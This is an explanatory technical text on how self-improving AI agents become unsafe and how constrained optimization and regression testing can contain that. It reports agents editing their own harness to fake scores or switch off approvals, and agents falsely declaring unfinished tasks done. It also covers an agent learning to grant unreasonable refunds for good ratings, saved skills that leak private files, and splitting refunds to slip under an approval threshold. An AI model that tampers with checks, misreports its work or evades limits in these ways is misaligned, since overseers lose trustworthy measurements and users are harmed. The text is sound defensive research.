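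The experiment covers one model and one optimized workflow, so it says little about how often scaffold tuning has this effect.

### Memory from past tasks

An agent's scaffold can also change without any code edits, through notes the agent saves about its work. The same researchers tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarizes strategies from its past runs and reads the summaries before new tasks. They ran it on the much larger model Qwen3-Coder-480B, had it fix software bugs for three rounds, and then gave it the RedCode-Gen requests.

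| | Without memory | With memory | With memory and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Attack success rate | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

The memory came from ordinary repair work, yet it removed nearly half of the refusals. Fewer than half of the lost refusals became successful attacks. The rest probably became irrelevant or incomplete code, which the test's grader scores separately. Warning the agent that the memories were for reference only and that it must decide for itself recovered about a quarter of the lost refusals.

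In another experiment, which is close to the retailer's situation, the researchers simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent that could look up its earlier cases and their customer ratings. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. A retailer that tested the agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

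To test more models, the researchers wrote 40 case histories by hand, covering sales, service, medicine and finance. Models that read these histories acted against the interests of users or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, and in 51.4% when given a similar warning. They never did so without the histories. Because the researchers designed the histories, these rates show how strongly memory can mislead a model but not how often it does so in normal use.

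### Saved skills: writing, retrieving, reusing

Many agents save whole procedures, called skills, as files to load for later tasks. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends local settings files to a team server, and to save the script as the standard setup. Much later, someone asks for the standard setup on a new computer. The agent loads the skill and sends that computer's private settings to an outside server, though nobody has asked for this.

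Harm of this kind occurs only if the agent writes an unsafe procedure into a skill, the skill is retrieved for a later task, and the agent follows it. To observe each step, Mao and colleagues ran agents through 25 series of 21 tasks. In each series, three harmful tasks alternated with three related harmless ones for the first 18 tasks. The software then erased everything except the saved skills and gave the agent three new harmless tasks. Mao and colleagues had already checked that an agent without saved skills handles the harmless tasks safely, so any harm on the last three is a negative flip caused by the skills.

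The study tested each of four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, with five methods for creating and revising skills. All four agents ran on the same model. One agent also had a built-in method, which brought the total to 21 combinations.

| Gate | Combinations that passed it |
|---|---|
| Wrote an unsafe skill | 21 of 21 |
| Retrieved an unsafe skill in the new session | 19 of 21 |
| Caused harm in the new session | 15 of 21 |

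The gates explain why the methods differed so much. EvoSkill led to harm with every agent, on 25% to 31% of the final tasks, while SkillOpt never did. With one agent, SkillOpt wrote unsafe skills that were worded very generally, but the agent never retrieved them. A tester who inspected only the saved files would have rejected SkillOpt, and checking only the final tasks would have missed files that might still cause harm later.

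Learning skills improved the agents' performance on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations and made them more likely to complete harmful tasks in 17. Half of the tasks that the agents learned from were harmful. When Mao and colleagues replaced these with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. The rate in a typical deployment would presumably be lower than 13.1%, both because fewer tasks would be harmful and because Mao and colleagues deliberately chose types of harm that carry over.

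Their remedy, SafeEvolve, works at two of the gates. When the agent writes a skill, a language model rates its risk and marks the unsafe passages. Another model may delete or narrow those passages but may not add text, and the repaired skill replaces the original only if it still loads and has a lower risk rating. When a later task needs a skill, the software ranks the candidates by usefulness and risk. Every harmful outcome counts against the skills the agent had retrieved, and the software retires a skill once its count reaches a threshold. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, also tests each repaired skill on harmless tasks before accepting it.

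Mao and colleagues compared these remedies with three others on one of the agents, OpenClaw, and averaged the results over two methods of learning skills. The table includes two of the three other remedies.

| Remedy | New tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill | New tasks with harm | New tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Same controls, guided only by usefulness | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
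| SecureClaw, a set of fixed security rules | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve cut harm by four fifths, but the agent also completed fewer of its new tasks. Much of the reduction does not require judging safety, since pruning skills by usefulness alone lowered harm to 8.0% and raised completion. SecureClaw reduced harm about as much as SafeEvolve without lowering task completion. Each rate covers 150 tasks, and SafeEvolve's lead over SecureClaw on harm was only one task. SafeEvolve's clear advantage is in retrieval, which matters if a retrieved unsafe skill that did no harm this time could do some later.

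### When the search edits its own measurements

A search with broad editing rights can also change the code that measures its results. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) calls this harness tampering. In the paper's opening example, two lines in a long, otherwise harmless edit replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it.

They classify each case by the part of the improvement loop it affects. The examples in the table show how their five categories apply to the retailer.

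| Part of the loop | Its job | Possible tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Runs a candidate | Runs it with the approval step switched off |
| Evaluation | Turns results into scores | Counts an unapproved refund as approved |
| Selection | Decides which candidate to keep | Skips the safety check for a high scorer |
| Recording | Saves versions and results | Overwrites the attack success rate with zero |
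| Propagation | Passes material to the next round | Leaves out the failed test cases |

They also classify tampering by which of seven obligations the edit breaks. These include measuring what the score is supposed to measure, keeping accurate records, staying within permissions, and doing everything the procedure requires. The definitions do not depend on intent, so an edit can count as tampering even when the model that wrote it only made a mistake.

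Wang and colleagues inserted tampering and matching harmless edits into recorded code changes to test how well language models tell the two apart. They then used one of these models, GPT-5.6 Luna, to audit published runs of five systems.

| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings still present in the best final agent, on average |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
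| DGM | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

In HyperAgents and DGM, some findings from the first ten rounds were still present after 80 to 100 rounds. HyperAgents mostly altered evaluation code, while ADAS mostly altered execution. An audit of only the scoring scripts would therefore have missed many of the findings in ADAS.

These findings come from one model, Luna, and are unconfirmed. In the planted test, Luna found 75% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. If it wrongly flagged ordinary harmless edits at the same rate, a round with ten of them would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. The real chance is probably lower, because Wang and colleagues wrote the planted harmless edits to resemble tampering. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but a constant error rate would not easily explain such large differences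 between systems.

Tampering can undermine any method that relies on measurement. If the retailer's search can edit the code that counts unapproved refunds, a count of zero doesn't establish that there were none.

### Safeguards outside the optimizer's reach

Safeguards kept outside the search's reach must therefore include the means of measurement. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, the scaffold under revision must never control its own permissions, grader or logs. An operating system can block all direct edits to those files by making them read-only. Memories and skills are harder to protect because the agent has to write them to learn. The paper recommends recording where each memory or skill came from and retesting old versions when the safety rules change, which can reveal a problem but not prevent it.

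The paper also compares a written rule with a check in code. Its coding agent sometimes declared a task finished without having changed or tested anything. On 20 tasks, it did this 3 times with the original scaffold and 6 times after the optimizer added a written rule against it. When code blocked such exits, it never did. The increase from 3 to 6 could be chance, but the written rule clearly did not solve the problem. When the researchers moved the scaffold to a stronger model, one run in 20 got past the code because the check had an exception for the agent's last turn. The check was part of the editable scaffold, so the experiment supports using code rather than text but doesn't test where the code should be.

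The retailer can move its approval rule into the payment service. The agent submits a refund request, and if the amount is over $200, the service waits for an employee's approval through a channel that the agent cannot write to. Only the service holds the credentials for making payments. No change to the prompt, memory, skills or workflow can then let a $900 refund go out without approval. This holds for every scaffold the search might produce, so the retailer does not have to retest the rule after each round.

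The guarantee covers only what the rule literally says. An agent could split a $900 refund into five payments of $180, and a search that rewards fast refunds might well find this, so the service should add up all refunds on an order. If the agent writes the summary that the employee reads, the search could also come to favor summaries that win approval over accurate ones. Showing the employee the original order and messages reduces this risk.

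The rule about other customers' accounts can largely move out of the scaffold too. If the database returns only the logged-in customer's records, the agent cannot reveal or change anyone else's. Someone who logs in with a stolen password could still fool the agent.

Fraud is different because no program can check exactly whether a damage claim is false. The retailer can add a filter and lock it, but the lock only keeps the search from editing the filter. Suppose the filter stops 90% of the false claims the agent writes. If scaffold tuning raises the share of fraud requests the agent carries out from 6% to 40%, the share that gets past the filter rises from 0.6% to 4%, even though the filter hasn't changed. That share could rise further, because a search that scores completed requests will favor wording that the filter misses.

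Limited evidence suggests that restricting the search need not reduce performance much, though locking any part of the scaffold may keep the search from finding the best one. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, a search that could change only one module at a time and had to pass validation checks solved 16 of 40 new tasks. A search free to rewrite everything solved 17 and used almost ten times as much text per task.

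When external code can't check a behavior, the search itself has to include safety as a constraint or an objective. *CAPO* notes that most prompt optimizers don't let users set a separate limit for safety, and offers a method that does. *MoMHa* (2026) optimizes scaffolds for accuracy, safety and token use together.

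## Constrained optimization: safety as a limit instead of a score

Suppose the retailer decides that its agent may carry out at most 6% of harmful requests, however much a search improves everything else. Constrained optimization makes that decision part of the problem:

maximize R(p) subject to Cᵢ(p) ≤ τᵢ for every i

Here p is a candidate, such as a prompt, a scaffold or a set of weights. R(p) is its task score, Cᵢ(p) is a quantity to limit, such as the attack success rate, and τᵢ is the highest value of Cᵢ(p) the developer will accept. Each Cᵢ can have its own test cases.

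### How a weighted sum picks an unsafe prompt

Several of the repairs for quantization, including CAQ's loss, put safety into a weighted sum instead. To see the difference, suppose a search has found three prompts:

| Prompt | Ordinary requests completed (R) | Harmful requests carried out (C) | R − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 3% | 67 |
| Moderate | 76% | 6% | 70 |
| Lenient | 88% | 14% | 74 |

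With equal weights, the lenient prompt scores highest because a 12-point increase in completed requests outweighs an 8-point increase in harm. The 6% limit excludes it, and the moderate prompt is the better of the two that remain.

A heavier weight on safety would fix this case. The moderate prompt scores highest if each point of harm subtracts between 1.5 and 2 points from the task score. But the retailer can calculate that range only after seeing the candidates, and it will differ for another model or another set of prompts. A weight can also be too high. Dong and colleagues trained an agent with fixed penalties for extra tool calls and transfers to human staff. Under the stricter penalties, Qwen3-32B met every limit on 20 airline tasks but completed none of them.

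Sometimes no weight gives the highest score to the best prompt within the limit. If the moderate prompt completed 73% of requests instead of 76%, it would still be the best choice within the limit, but it would need a weight above 1.875 to outscore the lenient prompt and a weight below 1 to outscore the strict one.

Another approach avoids weights by looking for the Pareto front. A candidate is on the front if no other candidate is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. All three prompts are on it, so somebody still has to choose among them. The whole front can also fall outside the limits, as it would if the system carried out more than 6% of harmful requests with every prompt the search found.

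### From a limit to an adjustable weight

With three candidates, the retailer can simply cross out the ones over the limit. A search that writes new prompts needs more guidance, because it has to decide how hard to push on each cost before it has found anything acceptable. The usual tool is the Lagrangian, which gives every limit a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0:

J(p, λ) = R(p) − Σᵢ λᵢ (Cᵢ(p) − τᵢ)

This represents the original problem if an opponent chooses the multipliers to make J as small as possible. If p is over any limit, the opponent can raise that limit's multiplier and lower J without bound. If p is within every limit, each bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than set the multipliers to zero, which leaves J = R(p). The prompt with the highest J against this opponent is therefore the best prompt within the limits, if one exists.

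In practice, the search alternates between the two sides. It looks for a prompt with a high J at the current multipliers, then moves the multipliers in the direction that lowers J. Because J changes with λᵢ at the rate −(Cᵢ − τᵢ), the update is

λᵢ ← λᵢ + β (Cᵢ(p) − τᵢ), kept between 0 and a cap

where β is the step size. A multiplier rises while the best current prompt is over the limit and falls when there is room to spare.

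Here are three rounds on the retailer's prompts, with percentages written as fractions, β = 4 and a starting multiplier of 1:

| Round | λ | J, strict | J, moderate | J, lenient | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.730 | 0.760 | **0.800** | 1.00 + 4 × 0.08 = 1.32 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.740 | 0.760 | **0.774** | 1.32 + 4 × 0.08 = 1.64 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 0.749 | **0.760** | 0.749 | 1.64 + 4 × 0 = 1.64 |

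The lenient prompt wins the first two rounds, and the multiplier rises each time. The moderate prompt wins the third round, and because it is exactly at the limit, the multiplier stops changing. The multiplier has settled between 1.5 and 2, and nobody had to know that range beforehand.

However, J is still a weighted sum at any given moment. If the moderate prompt completed only 73% of requests, the multiplier would keep swinging, and the highest-scoring prompt would alternate between the lenient and strict ones without ever being the moderate one. A search should therefore record the measurements for every candidate, then return the best one within the limits, even if another has a higher J.

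### CAPO: limits for prompts

CAPO, short for Constraint-Aware Prompt Optimization, uses this method to revise a system prompt while the model stays fixed. Dong and colleagues start from one prompt, set every multiplier to 1, and run up to six rounds:

1. Measure the task score and every cost for each prompt in the pool, and calculate J.
2. Draw four prompts to revise, favoring those with a high J.
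3. Have a language model summarize each prompt's failed tasks and its violations of each limit. Give the summary and the current multipliers to another model, which writes two revisions.
4. Measure the revisions, add them to the pool, and update the multipliers from the costs of the prompt with the highest J.
5. Keep the six prompts with the highest J.

The multipliers affect both the ranking and the instructions to the model that writes the revisions, so a limit that the search keeps breaking gets more weight in both. Stating the limits without adjusting any weights did not work. On airline tasks, that version made 207% more tool calls than the reference solutions, although the limit was 105% more.

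The main test used customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench in three domains (airline, retail and telecom) and two older OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1. It set limits on transfers to human staff, extra tool calls and prompt length. All the competing optimizers received the same measurements. APO and GEPA combined them with equal, fixed weights, while MOPO ranked prompts by Pareto front. CAPO's prompts stayed within every limit in all six combinations of domain and model. APO, GEPA and the original prompt each did so in one combination, and MOPO did so in none.

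The results for airline tasks with GPT-5.1 show what the other methods gave up:

| Prompt | Tasks completed | Transfers per 100 conversations | Extra tool calls | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | | 80 | 80% | 5,000 |
| Original | 55% | 95 | 92% | 300 |
| APO | 45% | 20 | 113% | 3,100 |
| GEPA | 65% | 30 | 152% | 4,720 |
| MOPO | 60% | 35 | 139% | 5,520 |
| CAPO | 45% | 55 | 77% | 2,960 |

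GEPA completed the most tasks but made two and a half times as many tool calls as the reference solutions. CAPO stayed within the limits but completed fewer tasks than the original prompt. This result contradicts Dong and colleagues' statement that their best feasible prompt at least matched the original's accuracy in every setting. The original prompt exceeded two limits, and meeting them may have caused the drop. In the other five settings, CAPO completed at least as many tasks as the original.

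These differences are small in absolute terms. The airline test had only 20 tasks, so 55% and 45% correspond to 11 and 9 tasks. The retail and telecom tests had 40 tasks each. On the airline tasks, GPT-5-mini with CAPO's prompt made 104.9% more tool calls than the reference solutions, just under the limit of 105%, with a standard error of about 9 points. On 20 new tasks, the same prompt would have roughly an even chance of exceeding the limit. Dong and colleagues describe feasibility as a measurement on their test set and do not guarantee it on unseen data. Such a guarantee would require a certificate.

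The result also depends on the step size, β. Of the four values tested on airline tasks, only β = 4 gave a feasible prompt.

None of the costs in this test measures harm, and limiting transfers could make an agent less safe. A search that penalizes transfers may select prompts that lead the agent to skip the required approval for large refunds, so the retailer should not count transfers made for those approvals.

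Safety is one of the constraints in a separate test, in which a chatbot solves school mathematics problems. The test sets limits on unrefused harmful requests, over-refusal, long answers, and errors in counting letters. Dong and colleagues tested both the standard version of CAPO and a variant that keeps every prompt in the pool eligible for revision.

| Prompt | Math problems solved | Harmful requests not refused | Harmless requests refused | Feasible |
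|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | | 5% | 12% | |
| Original | 93.0% | 0.8% | 17.2% | No |
| APO | 88.3% | 1.6% | 12.5% | No |
| GEPA | 92.2% | 0.8% | 15.6% | No |
| MOPO | 89.1% | 1.6% | 13.3% | No |
| CAPO | 89.8% | 0% | 7.8% | Yes |
| CAPO variant | 92.2% | 3.1% | 10.2% | Yes |

The variant solved more problems than standard CAPO, but the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from 0.8% to 3.1%, or from 1 of 128 requests to 4. The increase could be due to chance, but the method does nothing to prevent a decline in safety that stays within the limit. While the failure rate is below the limit, the multiplier falls, and if it reaches zero, the search gives safety no weight until a prompt breaks the limit. A retailer that wants no decline has to set the limit at or very close to the old rate.

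With so few test cases, one answer can decide whether a prompt passes. A 12% limit on 128 harmless requests allows 15 refusals. With APO's prompt, the model refused 16, and the over-refusal limit was the only one the prompt broke.

### MoMHa: a weighted sum for scaffolds

*MoMHa* searches over whole scaffolds and uses a weighted sum. Its system and its main baseline, an earlier system by Lee and colleagues, are both called Meta-Harness. Here, MoMHa refers to the new system and MH to the earlier one, which optimizes accuracy alone.

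In MoMHa, a coding agent writes each new scaffold h, which replaces the current best only if it has a higher value of

R(h) = accuracy + λ_s · safety − λ_t · tokens

The safety weight λ_s is 1, and λ_t is set so that saving 1,000 tokens counts as much as gaining one percentage point of accuracy. Both weights stay fixed throughout the search.

The safety tests check whether an agent considers what it knows about the user. Ordering a bottle of tequila is usually harmless, but the agent should refuse if the user has hepatitis. Half of the score comes from refusing requests that are unsafe for the user, and half comes from helping ordinary users with similar requests. MH averaged 0.569 across three sets of these tests, and MoMHa averaged 0.781.

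That comparison probably overstates the benefit of adding safety to the objective. For the safety tests, MH used a hand-prepared scaffold that no search had adapted, so some of the gain may come from searching on this kind of task, with or without a safety objective. TextGrad, a prompt optimizer without a separate safety objective, reached 0.747.

Even if the whole gain is real, the weighted sum doesn't protect it. With λ_s = 1, the search would accept a scaffold that gained 10 points of accuracy and lost 9 points of safety. The safety score is also an average, so it can hide a trade too. An agent that refuses 90% of harmful requests and helps with 66% of harmless ones scores 0.78, and so does one that refuses 66% of harmful requests and helps with 90% of harmless ones.

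MoMHa does enforce hard limits on the code it generates. It analyzes each new scaffold's code before running it and rejects any scaffold that imports a banned module or calls a banned function, however much that scaffold would improve accuracy. The retailer could treat behavior the same way by keeping MoMHa's search but rejecting every scaffold over the 6% limit before comparing the rest by R.

### A fixed penalty in training

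Researchers have also used multipliers to limit harm while training a model's weights. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2024) uses human judgments to train a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that scores harm. It then trains the language model to maximize the average helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score below a limit, adjusting a multiplier during training.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

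maximize R − λ · max(C − τ, 0)

Unlike the Lagrangian, this objective gives no credit for being well below the limit. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and R_max and that at least one possible model is within the limit. That model scores at least 0. A model that is over the limit by more than ε incurs a penalty of more than λε. If λ is at least R_max/ε, this penalty is larger than any reward, so the model's score is negative and it cannot be the highest-scoring model. The highest-scoring model is therefore over the limit by at most ε, and its reward is at least as high as that of any model within the limit.

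If the retailer tolerates an excess of one percentage point, λ must be at least 1/0.01 = 100. At λ = 100, the lenient prompt scores 0.88 − 100 × 0.08 = −7.12, while the other two keep their full task scores. The moderate prompt has the highest score even if it completes only 73% of requests, the case in which maximizing the Lagrangian never selects it.

The theorem is stated for rewards that can be negative, but its proof requires non-negative rewards. If rewards run from −R_max to R_max, the penalty has to be twice as large. The theorem also describes the best possible model, which training may never reach. With a large penalty (λ = 30), the cost model scored every tested answer as safe, but many answers became much less helpful. Pandit and colleagues therefore choose a moderate penalty by trial, without using R_max, so the theorem does not establish how safe their trained model is. Even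 if it did apply, it would bound only the average score from a cost model, which may differ from the actual harm.

### Limiting how many examples get worse

An average can also stay within its limit while a few cases get much worse. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use a chance constraint, which limits the share of cases that may get worse by more than a set amount. For each safety example, which pairs a prompt with a safe answer, they calculate

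Δ = log p₀(safe answer) − log p(safe answer)

where p₀ is the probability under a reference model and p is the probability under the model in training. A positive Δ means that the safe answer has become less likely.

Suppose 90 of 100 examples have not changed and the other 10 have Δ = 1, which means their safe answers are only 37% as likely as before. The average Δ is 0.1, so the model would meet a limit of 0.1 on the average. Entesari and Fazlyab instead require that at most 5% of examples have a Δ above 0.1, and this model fails because 10% do. The rule resembles the ban on negative flips but allows some exceptions.

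Gradient-based training cannot use a yes-or-no count directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count the same. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace each yes or no with max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0), which is at least 1 whenever Δ is above τ. If the average of these values is at most 5%, the share of bad cases is also at most 5%.

With their settings, β = 10 and τ = 0.1, the expression simplifies to 10 · max(Δ, 0), so they required the average of max(Δ, 0) to be at most 0.005. This still limits an average, but the limit is very strict, and improvements on some examples cannot make up for losses on others. A single example in 100 with Δ = 1 would be enough to bring the average to 0.01, twice the limit.

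At each training step, the method checks whether the ordinary update would break the condition too quickly and, if so, makes the smallest correction that prevents it:

d = −∇L − λ∇g, where λ = max(0, (κg − ∇g·∇L) / ‖∇g‖²)

d is the direction of the update, L is the ordinary training loss, and g is the amount by which the model exceeds the limit, which is negative when the model is under it. The constant κ sets how quickly the model may approach the limit. For example, if a model has two weights, the ordinary update is (3, 4), the model is exactly at the limit (g = 0), and increasing the first weight raises the safety cost (∇g = (1, 0)), then λ = 3. The corrected update is (0, 4), which leaves the first weight unchanged and changes the second as planned. The software recalculates λ at every step, so there is no multiplier to tune.

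Entesari and Fazlyab first trained three models on safe answers, then fine-tuned each on 1,000 examples, half of which were harmful. The table gives the results when the other half were mathematics problems. They used an automatic classifier to judge the models' answers to 700 harmful prompts.

| Model | Harmful answers: before → ordinary training | Harmful answers: before → constrained training | Math accuracy: before / ordinary / constrained |
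|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% → 63.7% | 35.0% → 36.0% | 17.0% / 63.3% / 26.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% → 68.1% | 54.6% → 54.8% | 25.0% / 30.0% / 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% → 89.4% | 78.6% → 79.4% | 17.5% / 35.5% / 26.8% |

The constraint kept harmful answers within about a percentage point of the starting rate in all three models. It also roughly doubled the time per training step, and the smallest model learned far less mathematics than it did without the constraint. The constraint reduced learning less on an easier task with fewer harmful examples. When Qwen-3.5-4B learned to classify film reviews from data that was 5% harmful, it gave harmful answers 31.1% of the time with the constraint and 42.5% without it, and its accuracy was 96.2% instead of 98.5%.

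Llama still gave harmful answers to almost four in five prompts because the constraint, like any relative limit, allows flaws the reference model already has. The choice of reference made this worse. Preliminary training on safe answers, which should have lowered the released model's rate of harmful answers, raised it from 55.3% to 78.6%, and Entesari and Fazlyab used the resulting model as the reference.

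The retailer could add the same constraint to distillation, with the student's weights before distillation as the reference. This makes sense only if the student already refuses harmful requests.

### What a limit needs in order to work

The developer must measure the cost accurately enough to guide the search. Dong and colleagues added random noise to the cost estimates that CAPO used to update its multipliers and check feasibility. At the lower of two noise levels, the retail prompt stayed feasible, but the airline and telecom prompts each broke at least one limit. The noise was severe, with a standard deviation of 0.5 when the airline limit on transfers was 0.35 per conversation. The retailer has a milder version of the same problem. With 200 harmful requests and a true rate of 6%, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, more than a quarter of the limit, so the multiplier would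 rise and fall partly by chance. One remedy is to search with a stricter limit, such as 4%, and apply the 6% limit to the final candidate. Entesari and Fazlyab propose a similar buffer because they estimate their constraint from small batches.

A search also needs to start at a feasible point or be able to reach one. Constrained fine-tuning starts at one automatically, since every Δ is zero before training begins. CAPO usually started outside its limits and reached a prompt that met them, but it failed to do so when Dong and colleagues lowered the airline limit on extra tool calls to 50%. The multiplier climbed to its cap of 10, and no prompt met the limit. The returned prompt also led to 95 transfers to human staff per 100 conversations, far above the usual limit of 35. When a multiplier stays at its cap, the limit may be out of reach, and the developer should reject the result instead of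 deploying the least bad prompt.

Leaving safety until the end can make it harder to find a candidate that meets the safety limit. In *MoMHa*, a search that first maximized accuracy and only then reduced token use did worse than one that pursued every objective from the start, because the first phase had fixed the scaffold's structure. Months of tuning before a safety check could likewise fix a structure that is hard to make safe.

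Finally, the measure must stay valid when an optimizer works against it. According to Pandit and colleagues, Safe RLHF's cost model reacted more to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical" than to an answer's meaning. It labeled 422 of 466 safe answers as unsafe. Such a model can also miss harmful answers that avoid those words, and training against it rewards such answers.

They attribute part of the problem to training on comparisons. When people compare two harmless answers, the cost model learns to give the slightly less safe one a higher cost. Five answers produce ten comparisons but only five labels of "safe" or "unsafe", so the comparisons can push a safe answer over the line. Pandit and colleagues trained a new cost model on the labels alone, and it misjudged 22 of the 466 safe answers and missed 8 of 534 unsafe ones. They then tested the cost model and the fixed penalty separately,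 with human raters judging the answers:

| Cost model | Method of enforcing the limit | Safe answers | Safe and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's | Changing multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF's | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Changing multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The better measure of harm alone added 11 points of safe answers, the fixed penalty alone added 6, and the two together added 30. The test prompts came from Pandit and colleagues' own collection, which may favor their cost model, but strict enforcement clearly achieved little while the measure was poor. After the search, the retailer should have people, or a judge that the search never used, grade the winning candidate's answers.

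## Regression test suites: comparing behavior before and after each change

A candidate that meets every limit can still fail on requests that the old agent handled safely. To find these failures, the retailer must run both versions on the same cases and compare the results on each one. Software engineers call this regression testing, and a regression test suite is a set of cases they keep and run before and after each change.

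### What counts as a regression

In ordinary software, a regression test compares an output with the expected one, and any difference is a failure. A language model may answer the same request differently on two runs, so one changed answer proves little. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, therefore defines a regression by rates:

p_new < p_old − δ

Here p is the probability that the agent handles a case acceptably, and δ is the smallest drop in p that matters. Such a test needs a case, a way to judge answers, a number of runs and a value for δ.

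A regression test compares two versions of the same system and keeps the result for every case, whereas a benchmark score is a single average for one version, which is convenient for ranking systems.

Suppose the retailer expands its suite to 1,000 harmful prompts. The old agent handles 30 of them unsafely, and so does the new one:

| | New agent safe | New agent unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent safe | 950 | 20 |
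| Old agent unsafe | 20 | 10 |

The risk is 3% both times, so a limit on the average detects no change, but the step violates the pointwise rule 20 times.

The usual test for paired results is McNemar's, which leaves out the 960 prompts with the same result both times. If the step has not changed the overall risk, each of the other 40 is as likely to have become worse as better. A 20–20 split is therefore no evidence of a net change. With 30 worse and 10 better, the p-value would be about 0.002, meaning that if the overall risk had not changed, a split at least that uneven would occur about twice in 1,000 trials. Comparing only the totals, 30 unsafe answers against 50, gives a p-value of 0.02, which is weaker evidence.

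Pairing also reduces the number of test cases needed. If each version got its own cases, the retailer would need about 10,400 per version to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in risk from 6% to 7%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. With shared cases, about 2,600 would be enough if the step broke 2% of them and repaired 1%.

McNemar's test shows only whether the overall risk has changed, so the retailer still has to read the 20 new failures whatever the result.

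### Telling a flip from noise

Two runs of an unchanged agent could produce the same table. Suppose 90 of the 1,000 prompts each have a one-in-three chance of an unsafe answer, and the rest are always safe. Each run then gives about 30 unsafe answers. Between two runs, about 20 prompts (90 × 2/3 × 1/3) seem newly broken, and about 20 others seem repaired.

The retailer should therefore run the old agent twice and count the flips between those runs. It can then rerun the 40 changed prompts, say 20 times with each version. A borderline prompt will produce about 7 unsafe answers out of 20 with both versions, while a prompt that the step broke will produce clearly more with the new one. The retailer should leave the original runs out of these counts, because it used them to choose the prompts.

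*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this randomness in the answers from the noise from the choice of questions. Repeated runs reduce only the first, while pairing can reduce the second because both versions answer the same questions.

A model's answers can change between runs even when it always chooses its most probable word. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested two models that pick one option from a fixed list. On 2,400 questions, restarting the serving program vLLM with identical settings changed up to 22 answers, while restarting llama.cpp, another serving program, changed none. Quantization to 4 bits changed 84 to 139 answers, well above the variation from restarts. Quantization to 8 bits changed 21 to 51, and the low end of that range is hardly distinguishable from the effect of a restart.

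Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, applied the whole procedure to refusals. They studied a shortcut for mixture-of-experts models that runs only about two thirds of the usual experts for each token. It takes one line of configuration and generates text up to 28% faster. They put 472 harmful requests inside a jailbreak that forbids apologies and disclaimers, and a classifier judged the answers. These are the flips for Qwen1.5-MoE:

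| Comparison | Safe → harmful | Harmful → safe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, run twice | 9 | 11 |
| Original model against fewer experts | 101 | 14 |

Noise alone produced about as many repairs, but only about a tenth as many new failures. The share of harmful answers rose from 46.6% to 65.0%, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than two points.

### Flips in compressed models

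The word "flip" comes from *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), which compared six quantization schemes on seven tests. Accuracy changed by no more than about two percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong.

Their explanation is that rounding most easily swaps options with similar probabilities, so an answer is more likely to change when its margin, the gap in probability between the model's best and second-best options, is small. On one test, Llama-2-70B's average margin was 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, and a 4-bit format changed 5.0% of its right answers but 13.2% of its wrong ones. The model had more right answers than wrong ones to begin with, and only some of the changed wrong answers became right, so roughly as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

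According to Blagojevich and Sunderland's summary, Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) found that quantization shrinks margins roughly linearly, and used this to predict flip rates in 16 models with a median error of one percentage point. Almeida Felicio, according to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), found that the flip rate is close to the average amount of probability that compression shifts between options.

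Gains and losses can cancel almost perfectly. When Blagojevich and Sunderland ran a 4-bit version of the larger model on 31,275 questions, the number of right answers changed by six, but 436 answers became worse. Repeating the quantization can also cause flips. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), some 8-bit image classifiers kept their accuracy while 2.4% to 4.1% of their decisions changed. Two builds made with different calibration samples disagreed about as often.

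Refusals need not balance in this way. In Qwen1.5-MoE, 101 answers became harmful and only 14 became safe.

### Building a suite and deciding when to run it

A suite starts with a fixed set of test cases for each stated risk. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists questions with known answers, requests that violate policy, attempts to extract private data, probes for bias, and adversarial prompts. The retailer would add ordinary requests, including honest complaints that resemble fraud, to measure over-refusal. Every failure found in use becomes a new case, so the suite can detect it if a later change brings it back.

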